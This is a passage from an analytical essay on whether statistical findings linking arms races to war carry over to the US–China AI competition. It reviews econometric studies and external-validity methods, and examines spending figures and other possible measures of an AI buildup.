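The country fixed effect $\mu_i$ absorbs whatever stays the same about a country, such as a hostile neighbour, so the estimate comes from comparing a country's high-spending years with its low-spending years. The term $\lambda_t$ accounts for years that were unusually violent everywhere. The equation includes the previous year's conflict because wars last. A country already in a conflict was about 65 percentage points more likely to be in one the next year, other things equal.

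Without these controls, a 12% rise in spending, the average size of a yearly change, was associated with an increase of about half a percentage point in the chance of conflict. With all the controls, the increase shrank to about 0.05 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.14 to +0.24. Even the top of that range is small compared with the 26% of country-years in which conflict occurred.

Benmelech and Monteiro argue that the true effect is probably lower than their estimate, because governments that expect a war tend to spend more beforehand, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is. They therefore treat the estimate as an upper limit and conclude that military spending does not raise the risk of conflict in the short run.

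They then measured conflict up to 20 years later instead of in the same year. A 12% rise in spending was associated with a lasting fall of roughly 2% in the chance of conflict a decade on. These are percentages of the average risk, so a 2% fall would take the chance from 26% to about 25.5%. Raising spending by 12% a year for ten years would lower the risk by 8.3%. The fall appeared in democracies, but in autocracies the same increase was associated with a 0.84% rise in risk.

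The whole decline in conflict came from conflicts within states, not wars between them. At the country level, military spending had no discernible effect on interstate conflict. Countries were in an internal conflict in 24% of the years and in an interstate one in only 3%, so the overall result, which looks like a modest success for deterrence, mostly reflects conflict between governments and rebels. It provides very little evidence about whether one great power deters another.

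Their analysis of pairs comes closer to the arms race question. It includes at most 61 conflicts, 50 of them between states, and only 40 that involved direct fighting and had usable spending data. They found that spending had no significant effect on direct conflict at any point in the following 20 years, although the estimates turned negative after about ten. When they added indirect conflict, such as supporting the other side's enemies, an 11% rise in the pair's combined spending went with a fall of about 5.4% in the chance of conflict ten years later. That is about a tenth of a percentage point, because the average chance was only 2% a year.

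Benmelech and Monteiro take this as a sign that spending deters interstate conflict, perhaps more effectively than it deters civil war. The evidence for that is thin, because the result is significant only when indirect conflicts are counted and the sample is limited to pairs of countries that had at least one direct or indirect conflict between 1948 and 2023. They left out the other pairs because spending could hardly affect the chance of war between countries like Nigeria and Chile. But this also excludes any pair that armed and avoided conflict, which would be the clearest success for deterrence. When they included all pairs, they found no significant effect.

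### Why the two literatures can disagree

Much of the conflict between these results arises because the studies define arming differently. Benmelech and Monteiro add the two countries' budgets together. If one state spends 900 and the other 10, doubling the smaller budget raises the total by only 1.1%, while a 10% increase in the larger budget raises it by almost 10%. A high total can therefore come from one state arming alone. It can also come from two states arming for unrelated reasons, a problem that the older studies of buildups share.

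Some studies measure the level of military spending, while studies of arms races look for unusual growth. Suppose a state spends 100 a year for a long time, increases its budget by 10% a year for five years, and then keeps it at 161 for twenty years. A study of growth would record a five-year buildup, while a study of levels would also record high spending in the twenty years that followed. If the danger of war is greatest while forces are growing and then fades, the first study will find that arming is dangerous and the second may find that it is safe, even though both are right about what they measured.

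The studies also measure different outcomes. Benmelech and Monteiro count a border clash that kills 30 people as a conflict, but it is far below the usual threshold for war. Arming could plausibly make governments avoid small clashes while making the remaining ones worse. The economists partly checked this by repeating their country-level analysis for conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and found a larger long-run fall of 4.4%. They again found no effect on interstate conflict. The threshold alone is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement.

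The period probably matters more. The study by Gibler and colleagues covers 1816 to 1993, while the economists' data begin in 1948. Sample's later work, as Nioutsikos and colleagues report it, found the link between buildups and war among major powers only before 1945. The economists also re-estimated their short-run equation on samples with the same start year but successively later end years. The coefficient on spending began to decline in the 1970s but remained positive in samples ending before 1997, after which it became indistinguishable from zero. Since each longer sample still contained the earlier decades, the later years must have pulled the estimate down. But by the economists' own argument about anticipation, the early positive estimate may also be too high, so it isn't good evidence that spending used to cause conflict.

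The economists' design has an advantage over the simple tables because its fixed effects remove one source of spurious correlation. In the made-up example above, they would compare each pair only with itself, and the fivefold gap would vanish. But fixed effects also prevent the design from detecting any harm done by a level of armament that never changes, and they don't control for changes in hostility. A pair that is friendly in one decade and close to war in the next has the same fixed effect in both.

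The remaining problem is reverse causation, in which states arm because they expect war. It biases both literatures towards finding that arms are dangerous, so it weakens the positive findings on arms races and should strengthen a study that finds no danger. The economists' reasoning on this point holds only if no other errors bias the estimate downwards. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Arms* that missing values and measurement error in military spending data threaten existing findings. Random errors in a measure of spending usually pull its estimated effect towards zero, and fixed effects often make this worse by removing the large, stable differences that the data capture best. An estimate subject to both biases is therefore not a safe upper limit on the true effect.

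The economists had only 40 direct conflicts to work from, so they could easily have missed a danger confined to mutual buildups between established rivals. Their results are better evidence against the broad claim that more military spending leads to more conflict, but few of the arms race researchers now defend that claim.

### The most defensible causal reading

The evidence best supports an indirect and conditional link between arms races and war. Rivalry explains a large part of why the two occur together, and between states with no quarrel, a mutual buildup is usually a coincidence. Between states with a long record of disputes, an arms race probably adds some danger of its own, though how much is uncertain. The ratio of 4.3 in mature rivalries probably overstates the causal effect, because governments arm when they see a war coming and because hostility varies within a rivalry.

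A case from 1912–14 offers some evidence that arms races can help cause war. After losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman Empire ordered two modern battleships. Greece ordered its own, but they were due to arrive later. Nioutsikos and colleagues write that the Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, and the army planner Ioannis Metaxas then seriously explored attacking before the Ottoman ships came. The two states were already enemies, but the battleships gave Greek leaders a reason to fight soon. The First World War began before any attack, and Britain seized the Ottoman ships. The episode therefore doesn't count as a war that followed an arms race, but it does show that arming changed what a government was willing to consider.

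Researchers in the steps-to-war tradition would give arming a larger role. Nioutsikos and colleagues cite work by Vasquez and Paul Senese in which arms races had a strong independent influence on escalation before the nuclear era, and work by Sample in which buildups before 1946 mattered even apart from rivalry. Scholars who start from rivalry reply that arms races matter mainly as part of a relationship that was already dangerous. Benmelech and Monteiro think that military spending deters war in the long run, so they dispute the direction of the effect as well as its size.

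Researchers could better judge whether arms races cause war or accompany it if they knew why each state armed. The most useful comparison would be between rivals that armed against each other and equally hostile rivals that armed at the same time because of some third country. If the first group fought more often, the difference would be hard to explain by rivalry alone. Researchers can't sort the pairs into these groups using spending figures, and Nioutsikos and colleagues think that doing so requires close study of individual cases.

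## Stating what must hold for the result to transfer

Even proof that arms races cause wars between rivals would leave open whether the result applies to the United States and China in AI. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, separate the causal question from the question of external validity by writing an estimate as a sum:

$$\hat{\delta}_S = \delta_P + b_{S1} + b_{S2} + b_P + b_V$$

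Here $\hat{\delta}_S$ is the effect that researchers estimate from a sample, and $\delta_P$ is the true effect in the population of interest. The errors $b_{S1}$ and $b_{S2}$ arise when the states that armed differed from those that did not, either in how likely they already were to fight or in how strongly arming affected them. The error $b_P$ arises when cases outside the sample respond differently from cases inside it. The error $b_V$ arises when researchers measure something other than what they care about, such as defence budgets instead of AI. Better causal research can remove $b_{S1}$ and $b_{S2}$ but not $b_P$ or $b_V$, and Findley and colleagues see no reason to assume that the last two are smaller than the first two.

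Transporting a result means applying it to a population other than the one the sample came from, which is usually harder than generalizing it to the original population. The historical data include the US–China pair, but as two states with armies and navies, so applying the findings to their AI race is a case of transport.

Even for ordinary wars, it is unclear what population the historical cases represent. Slough and Tyson (2024), in *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation*, think it is hard to believe that these cases are a sample, because that would require a "grand population of all potential wars", including ones that never happened, from which the actual wars were drawn.

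### Where the cases can differ

An older scheme, which Findley and colleagues credit to Cronbach and Shapiro, compares a study with its target on four dimensions: units, treatments, outcomes and settings. Findley and colleagues add time and mechanisms, meaning the causal steps from treatment to outcome. The table applies all six to arms races.

| Dimension | Historical studies | US–China AI contest | What must hold |
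|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Many pairs of states, often major powers or rivals | One pair of rival great powers | This pair responds to arming much as the others did |
| Treatment | Fast growth in military spending or personnel on both sides | Fast growth in AI capacity, much of it in private companies | AI growth affects the rival government as growth in forces did |
| Outcome | War, usually with at least 1,000 battle deaths | War, but also sabotage or cyberattacks short of war | The claim is about war only, or lesser attacks follow the same pattern |
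| Setting | Mostly pairs in which at least one state had no nuclear weapons | Both states have nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons do not cancel or reverse the effect |
| Time | From 1816, with dispute records ending in 2014 | Mainly the 2020s onwards | Newer conditions do not change the effect |
| Mechanisms | Mistrust, stronger hardliners, pressure to strike early | Possibly the same | At least one of these routes to war is still open |

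The last column matters most because a list of differences does not show whether the result transfers. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers readily list threats to a transfer but rarely state the assumptions that would justify one. Listing threats looks more prudent than stating an assumption that others can attack. But any two cases differ in countless ways, and a difference blocks the transfer only if it changes the effect of arming. For example, the United States and China have far more people than most past rivals, but there is no obvious reason why that would change the effect.

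Differences can also matter in combination. Findley and colleagues imagine a survey experiment in Liberia in 2000 on whether an aid project increases social trust. The result might hold in another year, or with another measure of trust, but not if both change. In the AI case the treatment, the setting and the period all change, so arguing for each row of the table separately is not quite enough.

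Analysts also have to decide what belongs in each row before looking at the results. Findley and colleagues warn that researchers who define their population afterwards can pick one that confirms their theory. An analyst who counts AI competition as an arms race when the historical finding is alarming, but limits the term to warships when it is reassuring, can use the finding to support any conclusion.

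### The size, the direction or the mechanism

People who say that the arms race findings apply to AI may mean different things. The strongest claim is that the size of the effect carries over, so an AI buildup would make a US–China dispute two or three times as likely to become a war. A weaker claim, which is easier to defend, is that only the direction carries over, so an AI race raises the risk of war by some unknown amount. An even weaker claim is that one mechanism carries over, for instance that a state that thinks it is falling behind is tempted to strike early.

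Slough and Tyson give exact definitions of the claims about size and direction. Let $\tau_m(\omega', \omega'' \mid \theta)$ be the effect of moving from treatment level $\omega'$ to level $\omega''$ in setting $\theta$, when researchers measure the outcome in way $m$. For arms races, $\omega'$ could be ordinary military spending and $\omega''$ a rapid buildup. An effect has exact external validity between settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ if

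$$\tau_m(\omega', \omega'' \mid \theta) = \tau_m(\omega', \omega'' \mid \theta')$$

for almost every measure and almost every pair of treatment levels. It has sign-congruent external validity if the two sides need only have the same sign. The exact version implies the sign-congruent one, but the reverse is not true.

Arming can affect the chance of war differently in two pairs of states even if the same mechanism operates in both. Suppose that arming raises one pair's yearly chance of war by 3 percentage points by frightening the weaker side and lowers it by 1 point by making both sides cautious, for a net increase of 2 points. In another pair, fear adds the same 3 points, but caution takes away 4, so arming lowers the chance of war by 1 point. Showing that the fear exists in both pairs would therefore not show that arming makes war more likely in both.

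A government that could slow its AI programme without losing anything would need to know only the direction of the effect. If slowing down would mean giving up a lot, the government also needs some idea of the size. Findley and colleagues think researchers should usually tie their conclusions to mechanisms rather than specific estimates, because scales differ so much between settings. That advice fits this case well, since nobody knows how many army divisions correspond to a doubling of AI capacity.

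The direction of the effect can carry over even if no past case matches the AI contest, as long as the effect in the AI contest falls within the range of past effects and every effect in that range has the same sign. Arms races don't quite meet this condition, because the estimated effect was large in mature rivalries but absent in early ones, so the range includes zero. The evidence would then support saying that an AI race probably does not make war less likely, but not that it makes war more likely. Even this weaker claim depends on the AI contest falling within the range, which is uncertain because no past buildup consisted of a technology used mostly by civilians.

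### Comparing like with like

To learn whether an effect changes between settings, researchers need studies that differ in little besides the setting. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, call two studies harmonized if they compare the same treatment levels and measure the outcome in the same way. They prove that without harmonization, even comparing whether the effects are positive or negative can mislead. Two drug trials that use different doses, for example, can get different results even if the drug works the same way in both groups of patients.

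Two estimates can therefore differ because of chance, the setting or the design of the studies. The debate over arms races shows how much design can matter, since Wallace's risk ratio was about ten times Diehl's. If someone had applied Wallace's method only to the years before 1945 and Diehl's only to the years after, the tenfold drop would have looked like strong evidence that nuclear weapons made arms races safer, even though most of it would have come from the change of index and case list.

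Adding more studies helps to average out chance but does not solve this problem. Slough and Tyson show that each additional study with a different design can add situations in which findings differ in sign because of design, but cannot remove any. A review that pooled studies of spending levels, spending growth and personnel would have more data than any one of them, but its question would be less definite.

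They also warn against the common shortcut of concluding that two effects differ because one study finds a statistically significant effect and another does not. The second study may have had too few cases to detect one. This caution applies to Sample's later finding that buildups and war went together only before 1945. Showing that the effect changed would require comparing the two periods' estimates directly, using the same measure of a buildup in both.

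### A formula for transport

When the studied cases and the target differ in some measured condition, there is a simple way to adjust. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate it with a trial in Los Angeles whose results a researcher wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researcher can take the effect for each age group from Los Angeles and average these effects using New York's mix of ages. In symbols,

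$$P^*(y \mid do(t)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(t), z)\,P^*(z)$$

For arms races, the outcome $y$ is a dispute becoming a war, the treatment $t$ is a mutual buildup, and $z$ is the condition that differs. The symbol $\sum_z$ means adding up over all values of $z$. $P$ is a probability in the studied cases and $P^*$ a probability in the target, so $P^*(z)$ is the share of the target that has each value of $z$. The vertical bar means "given", and $do(t)$ means that someone sets the treatment from outside, as in an experiment. The historical tables contain only observed buildups, so anyone who puts their percentages into the formula assumes that the causal problem has been solved.

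Let $z$ record whether both states in a dispute have nuclear weapons. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| States in the dispute | Share of past disputes | Share in the target case | War after a buildup | War without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one has nuclear weapons | 95% | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| Both have nuclear weapons | 5% | 100% | 4% | 2% |

Across the past cases, the chance of war is 0.95 × 27% + 0.05 × 4%, or 25.9%, after a buildup and 0.95 × 9% + 0.05 × 2%, or 8.7%, without one. A buildup therefore makes war about three times as likely and adds 17 percentage points to the risk. For the United States and China, the weights are 0 and 1 instead of 0.95 and 0.05, so the chance of war is 4% after a buildup and 2% without one. A buildup then makes war twice as likely and adds 2 percentage points.

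The two-century average no longer affects the answer, which depends only on the bottom row of the table. Nineteenth-century disputes have zero weight, however many there are. If the dataset has 1,500 disputes, the bottom row has 75. Suppose that 25 of these followed a buildup and 50 did not, and that one dispute in each group became a war. These counts give the 4% and 2% in the table. By the approximation used earlier for the historical studies, the 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.13 to 31, which is compatible with either a much lower or a much higher risk of war after a buildup. If the one war after a buildup had killed slightly fewer than 1,000 people, it would not have counted as a war, and the 4% estimate would have been zero.

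The estimate becomes somewhat more precise if we assume that a buildup multiplies the risk by the same factor in both rows. The top row suggests a factor of three, which would raise the 2% risk to 6%. But this assumes that nuclear weapons make every dispute less dangerous without changing the relative effect of a buildup, which is what people disagree about.

### When the adjustment fails

The formula works only if arming has the same effect within each group in the studied cases and the target. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can fail when $z$ is only a stand-in for the condition that matters. Suppose the researcher in Los Angeles had recorded language skills instead of age. If New Yorkers acquire those skills younger, people with equal skills in the two cities differ in age and may respond differently to the treatment. Having nuclear weapons could similarly stand in for being able to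 strike back after a surprise attack. Two states with a few exposed bombs and two states with hidden submarines would fall into the same group, although deterrence might work quite differently in each pair.

The formula also fails if the treatment changes $z$. If $z$ is possession of nuclear weapons, an arms race can change it by leading a state to build its first ones, and part of the race's effect then comes through those weapons. This is a small problem for the United States and China, because both already have nuclear weapons. If $z$ were the size or safety of their arsenals, a buildup could change it, and we would have to weight the groups by how common they would be after the buildup.

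Adjusting for the wrong condition can be worse than not adjusting at all. In an example from Slough and Tyson's book, people may have either of two traits. The treatment has an effect of 1 on people with the second trait and 0.2 on everyone else, while the first trait makes no difference. Half of the sample has the second trait, so the average effect there is 0.6. In the target population 60% have it, so the true average effect is 0.68. But the researcher has measured only the first trait, which is less common in the target than in the sample. If the two traits have a correlation of 0.5 in the sample, reweighting by the first gives 0.54, which is further from 0.68 than the unadjusted 0.6.

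This mistake is easy to make with nuclear weapons because every pair of nuclear states belongs to the period after 1945, when much else about world politics also changed. If another change in that period made buildups less dangerous, a researcher who adjusts only for nuclear weapons will wrongly attribute the effect to them.

There must also be overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the target has to appear among the studied cases, both with the treatment and without it. One can see why by writing the formula as a set of weights. Each past dispute counts in proportion to

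$$\frac{P^*(z)}{P(z)}$$

In the made-up example, a dispute between two nuclear states has a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. Weighting makes the 75 disputes count as much as 1,500 without adding any information. If there had been no such disputes, the weight would be 1/0, which is undefined.

The old datasets overlap little with the US–China case on nuclear weapons and not at all on AI. They contain no AI buildups of the present kind, so they can't be used to estimate the chance of war after one, in any group. Reweighting can't fill this gap because it only changes how much existing observations count. Reweighting past races to resemble the United States and China in wealth, distance and nuclear weapons would therefore yield an estimate for a US–China race in conventional arms. Even a plausible estimate wouldn't show that the transfer was sound because, as Slough and Tyson point out, this kind of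 extrapolation assumes external validity and cannot test it.

We can get around this by describing the treatment more abstractly. If earlier buildups were dangerous because each government expected its rival to become much stronger, then battleships and AI may be two versions of the same treatment, and overlap returns. Economists do something similar when they treat very different policies as changes in people's income. A more abstract description covers more past cases, but makes it less certain that they all worked in the same way. Choosing how abstract to be requires a theory of why arms races are dangerous and a way to measure AI growth in that theory's terms.

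### Whether old findings expire

Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that overlap always fails to some degree, because we always apply evidence from the past to the future. Censorship research from before the mid-2000s could not account for smartphones. Once enough people had camera phones and internet access, censorship gave governments less control over information than before. Reweighting the older cases could not have revealed this, because none of them included smartphones.

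Extrapolation can still work well under good conditions. Munger describes a project that used census data from many countries to study whether parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have another. The researchers had 166 country-years of data, and with more than 50 of them they could generally predict the effect in the others without bias. But if a country strictly enforced a two-child limit, the effect there would be zero, regardless of the effect elsewhere. AI could likewise be a new condition under which findings from past arms races don't hold, and arms race researchers have far less data.

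Munger thinks that knowledge goes out of date at different speeds. He considers this a major problem for research on online behaviour, but thinks other errors matter more for most other social questions. An AI race combines a technology that changes within months with governments whose reasons for fearing each other may change slowly. Munger writes that theory is the best guide in a truly new setting.

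Replying to a later version of the argument, Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) object in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity* that every causal conclusion requires assuming that something stays the same. People expect a light switch to work tomorrow because they understand the mechanism and have no reason to think it will change overnight. Knowledge can also remain useful after the exact numbers are out of date. The germ theory of disease, for example, amounts to the advice to look for a microorganism, which is good advice even though many diseases have other causes.

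This reply supports a claim about mechanisms better than a claim about the size of the effect. A risk ratio of three depends on which states were rivals, what weapons they had and how they fought, all of which have changed. The fear of falling behind a dangerous neighbour could well persist from battleships to AI, because it isn't tied to any particular weapon. But Jang and colleagues do not say that mechanisms always last, and those of a government may be less stable than those of a light switch, which is much simpler.

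They add that social relationships often shift because people learn and adapt, and that researchers can study these shifts by looking at what the people involved want and what choices they have. Governments can also learn from earlier arms races. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American and Soviet leaders set up a direct line between their capitals to communicate faster in the next crisis. If such measures work, a later race may be less dangerous than an earlier one driven by the same fear.

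## Measuring an AI buildup without counting forces

The first step in applying the old findings is to decide whether the United States and China are in a mutual military buildup. The simplest way to decide is to ignore AI at first and code the pair from military spending, as a researcher in the 1980s would have done.

### The pair under the 8% rule

Diehl's rule requires military spending to grow by at least 8% a year on both sides for three years. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes yearly spending figures adjusted for inflation. SIPRI (2026) puts US spending in 2025 at $954 billion and China's at an estimated $336 billion. Its earlier fact sheets, *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2023* (Tian, Lopes da Silva and colleagues, 2024) and *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2024* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), give the growth rates for the previous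 two years.

| Real change in military spending | United States | China | Needed under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | +2.3% | +6.0% | +8% |
| 2024 | +5.7% | +7.0% | +8% |
| 2025 | −7.5% | +7.4% | +8% |
| Three years together | 0.0% | +21.8% | +26.0% |

Neither country reached 8% in any of the three years, or on average from 2016 to 2025. Over that period, US spending rose by 11% and China's by 62%, or about 1.2% and 5.5% a year, whereas growth of 8% a year would have doubled both.

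The institute revises its figures and has since raised its estimate of world growth in 2024 from 9.4% to 9.7%. But the pair would pass only if the institute's US figure for 2025 were wrong by more than 15 percentage points.

Under a literal reading of the old studies, a US–China dispute today would therefore count as one without a buildup, and about 8% of those disputes became wars. An analyst can use the 21% to 26% rate found for disputes after a buildup only by measuring arming in some other way.

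The 2025 fall in US military spending came mainly from a sharp cut in military aid, which SIPRI counts as spending by the donor, rather than from disarmament. According to Liang and colleagues, the 2024 total of $997 billion included $48.4 billion in supplemental money for Ukraine and $10.6 billion for Israel. Without that money, the 2024 total would have been $938 billion, and the 2025 figure would be an increase of less than 2% before inflation, so the United States still fails the arms race test.

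China met its half of the rule for a long time before the AI contest began. Tian and colleagues report that its military spending grew by just under 150% in 1994–2003 and again in 2004–13, but by only 60% in 2014–23. Annual growth therefore slowed from almost 11% to a little over 5%. A modern version of Horn's measure would give a mixed result, because China's spending growth has sped up since 2023 but remains below its long-run average.

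US military spending fell in 2025 but could soon rise sharply. Nan Tian, who directs SIPRI's military spending programme, told Asia Pacific Defence Reporter that the decline was "likely to be short-lived". CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* puts US defence and related spending at nearly $1.09 trillion in fiscal year 2026 and the Trump administration's request for 2027 at $1.54 trillion. That would be a 41% increase in one year, more than three years of 8% growth would produce.

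However, $350 billion of the request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority. If Congress grants everything except that money, the increase would be about 9%, or about 6% in real terms if inflation is, say, 3%. So whether the United States crosses the threshold in 2027 may depend on whether the reconciliation bill passes.

Even then, the pair would not meet the rule if China's defense budget kept growing at its current rate. The official budget for 2026 rose by 7%, which Asia Society's *China 5* describes as the slowest increase since 2021. China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026* counts it as the eleventh consecutive year of single-digit growth. Three years of 7% growth would total 22.5%, short of the 26% the rule requires. The classification would then depend on one percentage point a year, and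 the Chinese figures are not that accurate.

### Exchange rates and hidden spending

Between 2025 and 2026, China's official budget rose from 1.78 trillion to 1.91 trillion yuan, or about 7%. In CSIS's dollar figures, it rose from $244.8 billion to $276.7 billion, or 13%. Most of the gap between the two growth rates comes from the exchange rate, but a coder using the dollar figures would count China as meeting the threshold for the year. Using constant prices, as the table above does, avoids this mistake.

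In *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) compare the yuan's purchasing power in different parts of a military budget. At the 2017 market rate, 1,000 yuan were worth about $147. By their comparison of sergeants' wages, the same sum pays for labour that would cost the US Army about $370. But it bought only about $108 worth of machinery and equipment at American prices, because China paid more for some advanced equipment than the American price converted at the market rate.

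Some analysts estimate Chinese military spending at about $700 billion by applying one favourable conversion rate to the whole budget and counting spending outside the official budget for China but not for the United States. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham count the same categories for both countries and use separate rates for different parts of the budget. They estimate that China spent $471 billion in 2024, or 36% of comparable US spending of about $1.3 trillion.

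These corrections affect whether the two states count as similar in strength, but multiplying every year's spending by the same factor doesn't change its growth rate. The mix of spending can matter more. Robertson (2024) built separate price indices for China and found that its overall military spending had grown more slowly than people thought, while real spending on equipment had grown extremely fast. China might therefore have met a criterion based on weapons purchases in years when it didn't meet one based on total spending.

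Hidden spending works in a similar way. If $B$ is the official budget and true spending is larger by a fraction $h$, then growth in true spending is

$$1+g_{\text{true}} = (1+g_B)\times\frac{1+h_{\text{now}}}{1+h_{\text{before}}}$$

Hidden spending doesn't distort the growth rate if it stays a constant fraction of the announced budget, however large that fraction is. The US Defense Department estimated in 2025 that China spends 32% to 63% more than it announces. If the official budget grows by 7% a year for three years, the hidden fraction would only have to rise from 32% to 36% to lift true growth to 8% a year. Outsiders could easily miss that change because it is much smaller than the range of the department's estimate.

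The error could also go the other way. In 2002 the department thought that actual spending might be more than four times the official figure. If the gap has really shrunk that much, China's true spending has grown more slowly than its budget. So the growth rate in the Chinese half of the test is uncertain by a few percentage points in either direction, while the American half is clearly not met through 2025.

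### What could stand in for battleships

Total military spending is also a very insensitive measure of an AI buildup. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the US military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. That spending would have to grow more than twelvefold in a year to raise the whole budget by 8% on its own. A state starting from a similar share could triple its military AI spending two years in a row without that growth alone meeting the old 8% threshold.

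**Military AI budgets** are the nearest replacement. The 2027 US request includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. That includes $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal" of government-owned computing infrastructure. The remaining $12.5 billion includes the Maven Smart System and a network for directing fire. Much of the money is for linking forces together, so the total overstates spending on AI itself.

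China publishes no comparable figure. Its defence white papers mostly divide the budget into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment, and CSIS notes that the official total leaves out some military research. Equipment reached 42.4% of the total in 2024, the highest share on record, but that category covers everything from rifles to satellites. The 8% rule needs growth rates for both states, and only the United States publishes anything close to the right figure.

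**Fielded autonomous systems** look more like the ships and guns of earlier races because they could in principle be counted, but Washington mostly publishes budget figures. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* requests $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" as part of the $350 billion package. Most of this would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as the replacement for Replicator, an earlier drone initiative. Trimble reports in *Debrief* that the group started in late 2025 with $225 million and would receive $54.6 billion under the request, over 240 times as much.

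A coder should not treat that as a 240-fold buildup, because the amounts in Congress's bills are far smaller. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports $1 billion for the group, and MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports an additional $3 billion. Planned and actual buildups can differ by a factor of twenty or more, so the series should record what a government spends or, better, what its forces receive.

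Drones are also not the same as AI. An official told DefenseScoop (2026) that about $70 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons would go to existing systems and technologies, some of which may have a human pilot and little software of interest. According to the same briefing, capabilities now change within weeks, so an old drone can become a different weapon after an update. An inventory would miss such changes, and it would rank a thousand simple drones above a hundred good ones. Liang and colleagues mention new Chinese uncrewed aircraft and underwater vehicles in 2024, which shows that both states are developing drones but gives no rate of growth.

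Without the American package, one measure could even end up lower and the other higher than with it. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make 'Tradeoffs' For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that without the $350 billion the department might favour cheap autonomous weapons over expensive platforms. Total spending would then grow less, while autonomy would take a larger share of it.

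**Private investment in data centres** includes spending that military budgets leave out. Companies do most AI investment, as Scharre points out, and a government could use their computers and engineers in a crisis. But a data centre built to answer customers' questions looks the same in the accounts as one that could be used to plan a military campaign. Announced investment also runs ahead of construction, and the exchange-rate problem returns when comparing the two countries. If AI hardware resembles the equipment in the purchasing-power data, $100 of Chinese investment at market rates buys only about $73 worth of machines.

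The stock of advanced chips is closer to a physical count. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which compare chips to the uranium and plutonium that inspectors track. Chips are easier to count because a few large factories make them. But a company can rent chips in another country, and the size of a stock does not show who uses the chips or for what.

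Chip counts also don't measure improvements in algorithms, which can let a developer train a stronger model on the same hardware.

A simple model shows how much this matters. If $C$ is the computing power that a country uses and $A$ is how much its developers get out of each operation, then effective computing power is

$$E = C \times A$$

Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. A country that also increases its computing power by 50% then has 4.5 times as much effective computing power as before. A country that buys no new chips still has three times as much, if its developers learn the same methods. Both pass an 8% growth threshold, even if the second country's developers only read published papers. But a measure of the buildup can't leave out chips, because developers need them to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

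**Model capability** can be measured by testing models directly, without estimating inputs. Developers publish test scores, and outside groups run their own tests. But the 8% rule has no clear meaning for a test score. If a model improves from 90% to 95%, its score rises by less than 6%, which fails the rule, but its error rate falls by 50%. Whether the model meets the rule therefore depends on which number the coder picks. Public tests also cover the models companies release, which may be less capable than the ones they have internally and more capable than the ones either army uses.

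| Measure | Closest historical series | Main reason it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Total military spending | The same series, since 1816 | AI is too small a share to show up |
| Military AI budgets | None | China publishes no comparable line |
| Fielded autonomous systems | Whether a state had armed drones, but not how many | Hardware counts miss software |
| Private data-centre investment | None | Mostly commercial |
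| Chips and computing power | Energy use, iron and steel | Misses better algorithms |
| Model capability | None | Growth rates depend on the scale |

The row on chips may not measure a buildup. Arms race researchers had figures for energy, iron and steel, but used military spending and personnel instead. Battleships required steel, but producing more steel was not in itself arming. If computing power plays the same role in the AI contest, its growth isn't a buildup by that standard. Counting it would require an argument that computing power turns into military strength faster, or frightens a rival more, than steel did.

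### Would friendly countries pass too?

A good way to test a measure of rivalry is to apply it to pairs of countries that are not rivals. If it classifies friendly pairs as rivals too, it is measuring something other than rivalry.

The old rule does badly on this test. Eight countries in the institute's lists of the 40 largest military spenders increased their spending by at least 8% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025.

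| Country | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 76% | 12% | 11% |
| Denmark | 39% | 20% | 46% |
| Finland | 54% | 16% | 17% |
| Germany | 9.0% | 28% | 24% |
| Japan | 11% | 21% | 9.7% |
| Netherlands | 14% | 35% | 14% |
| Poland | 75% | 31% | 23% |
| Sweden | 12% | 34% | 24% |

Eight countries make 28 pairs, and all 28 count as mutual buildups. Fifteen are pairs of NATO allies, such as Germany and Poland. The other 13 include the pair of Japan and Algeria. Germany's growth in 2023 was close to the threshold, so a later revision could remove it, but that would still leave 21 pairs.

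Poland and Russia don't qualify if the rule requires 8% growth every year, because Russia's growth slowed to 5.9% in 2025. Yet one would expect at least one of them to be arming because of the other. So the rule currently misses a plausible race and includes 28 implausible ones, the same kind of coincidence that filled the historical data with pairs such as Britain and Benin.

The rule is likely to do worse on AI investment, because a commercial boom reaches many countries at once. Suppose AI investment grew in one year by 40% in the US, 25% in China and 20% in the UK. Both the US–China and US–UK pairs would pass, even if the threshold were raised to 15%. At most, the five-percentage-point gap between China and the UK could be a sign of rivalry. If investment also grew by 30% in France and 15% in Japan, China's 25% would be unremarkable.

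A coder should therefore compare China's growth with the whole spread of growth rates in friendly countries, using the same years and the same source. This comparison is harder for the United States because no friendly country has an AI industry of similar size.

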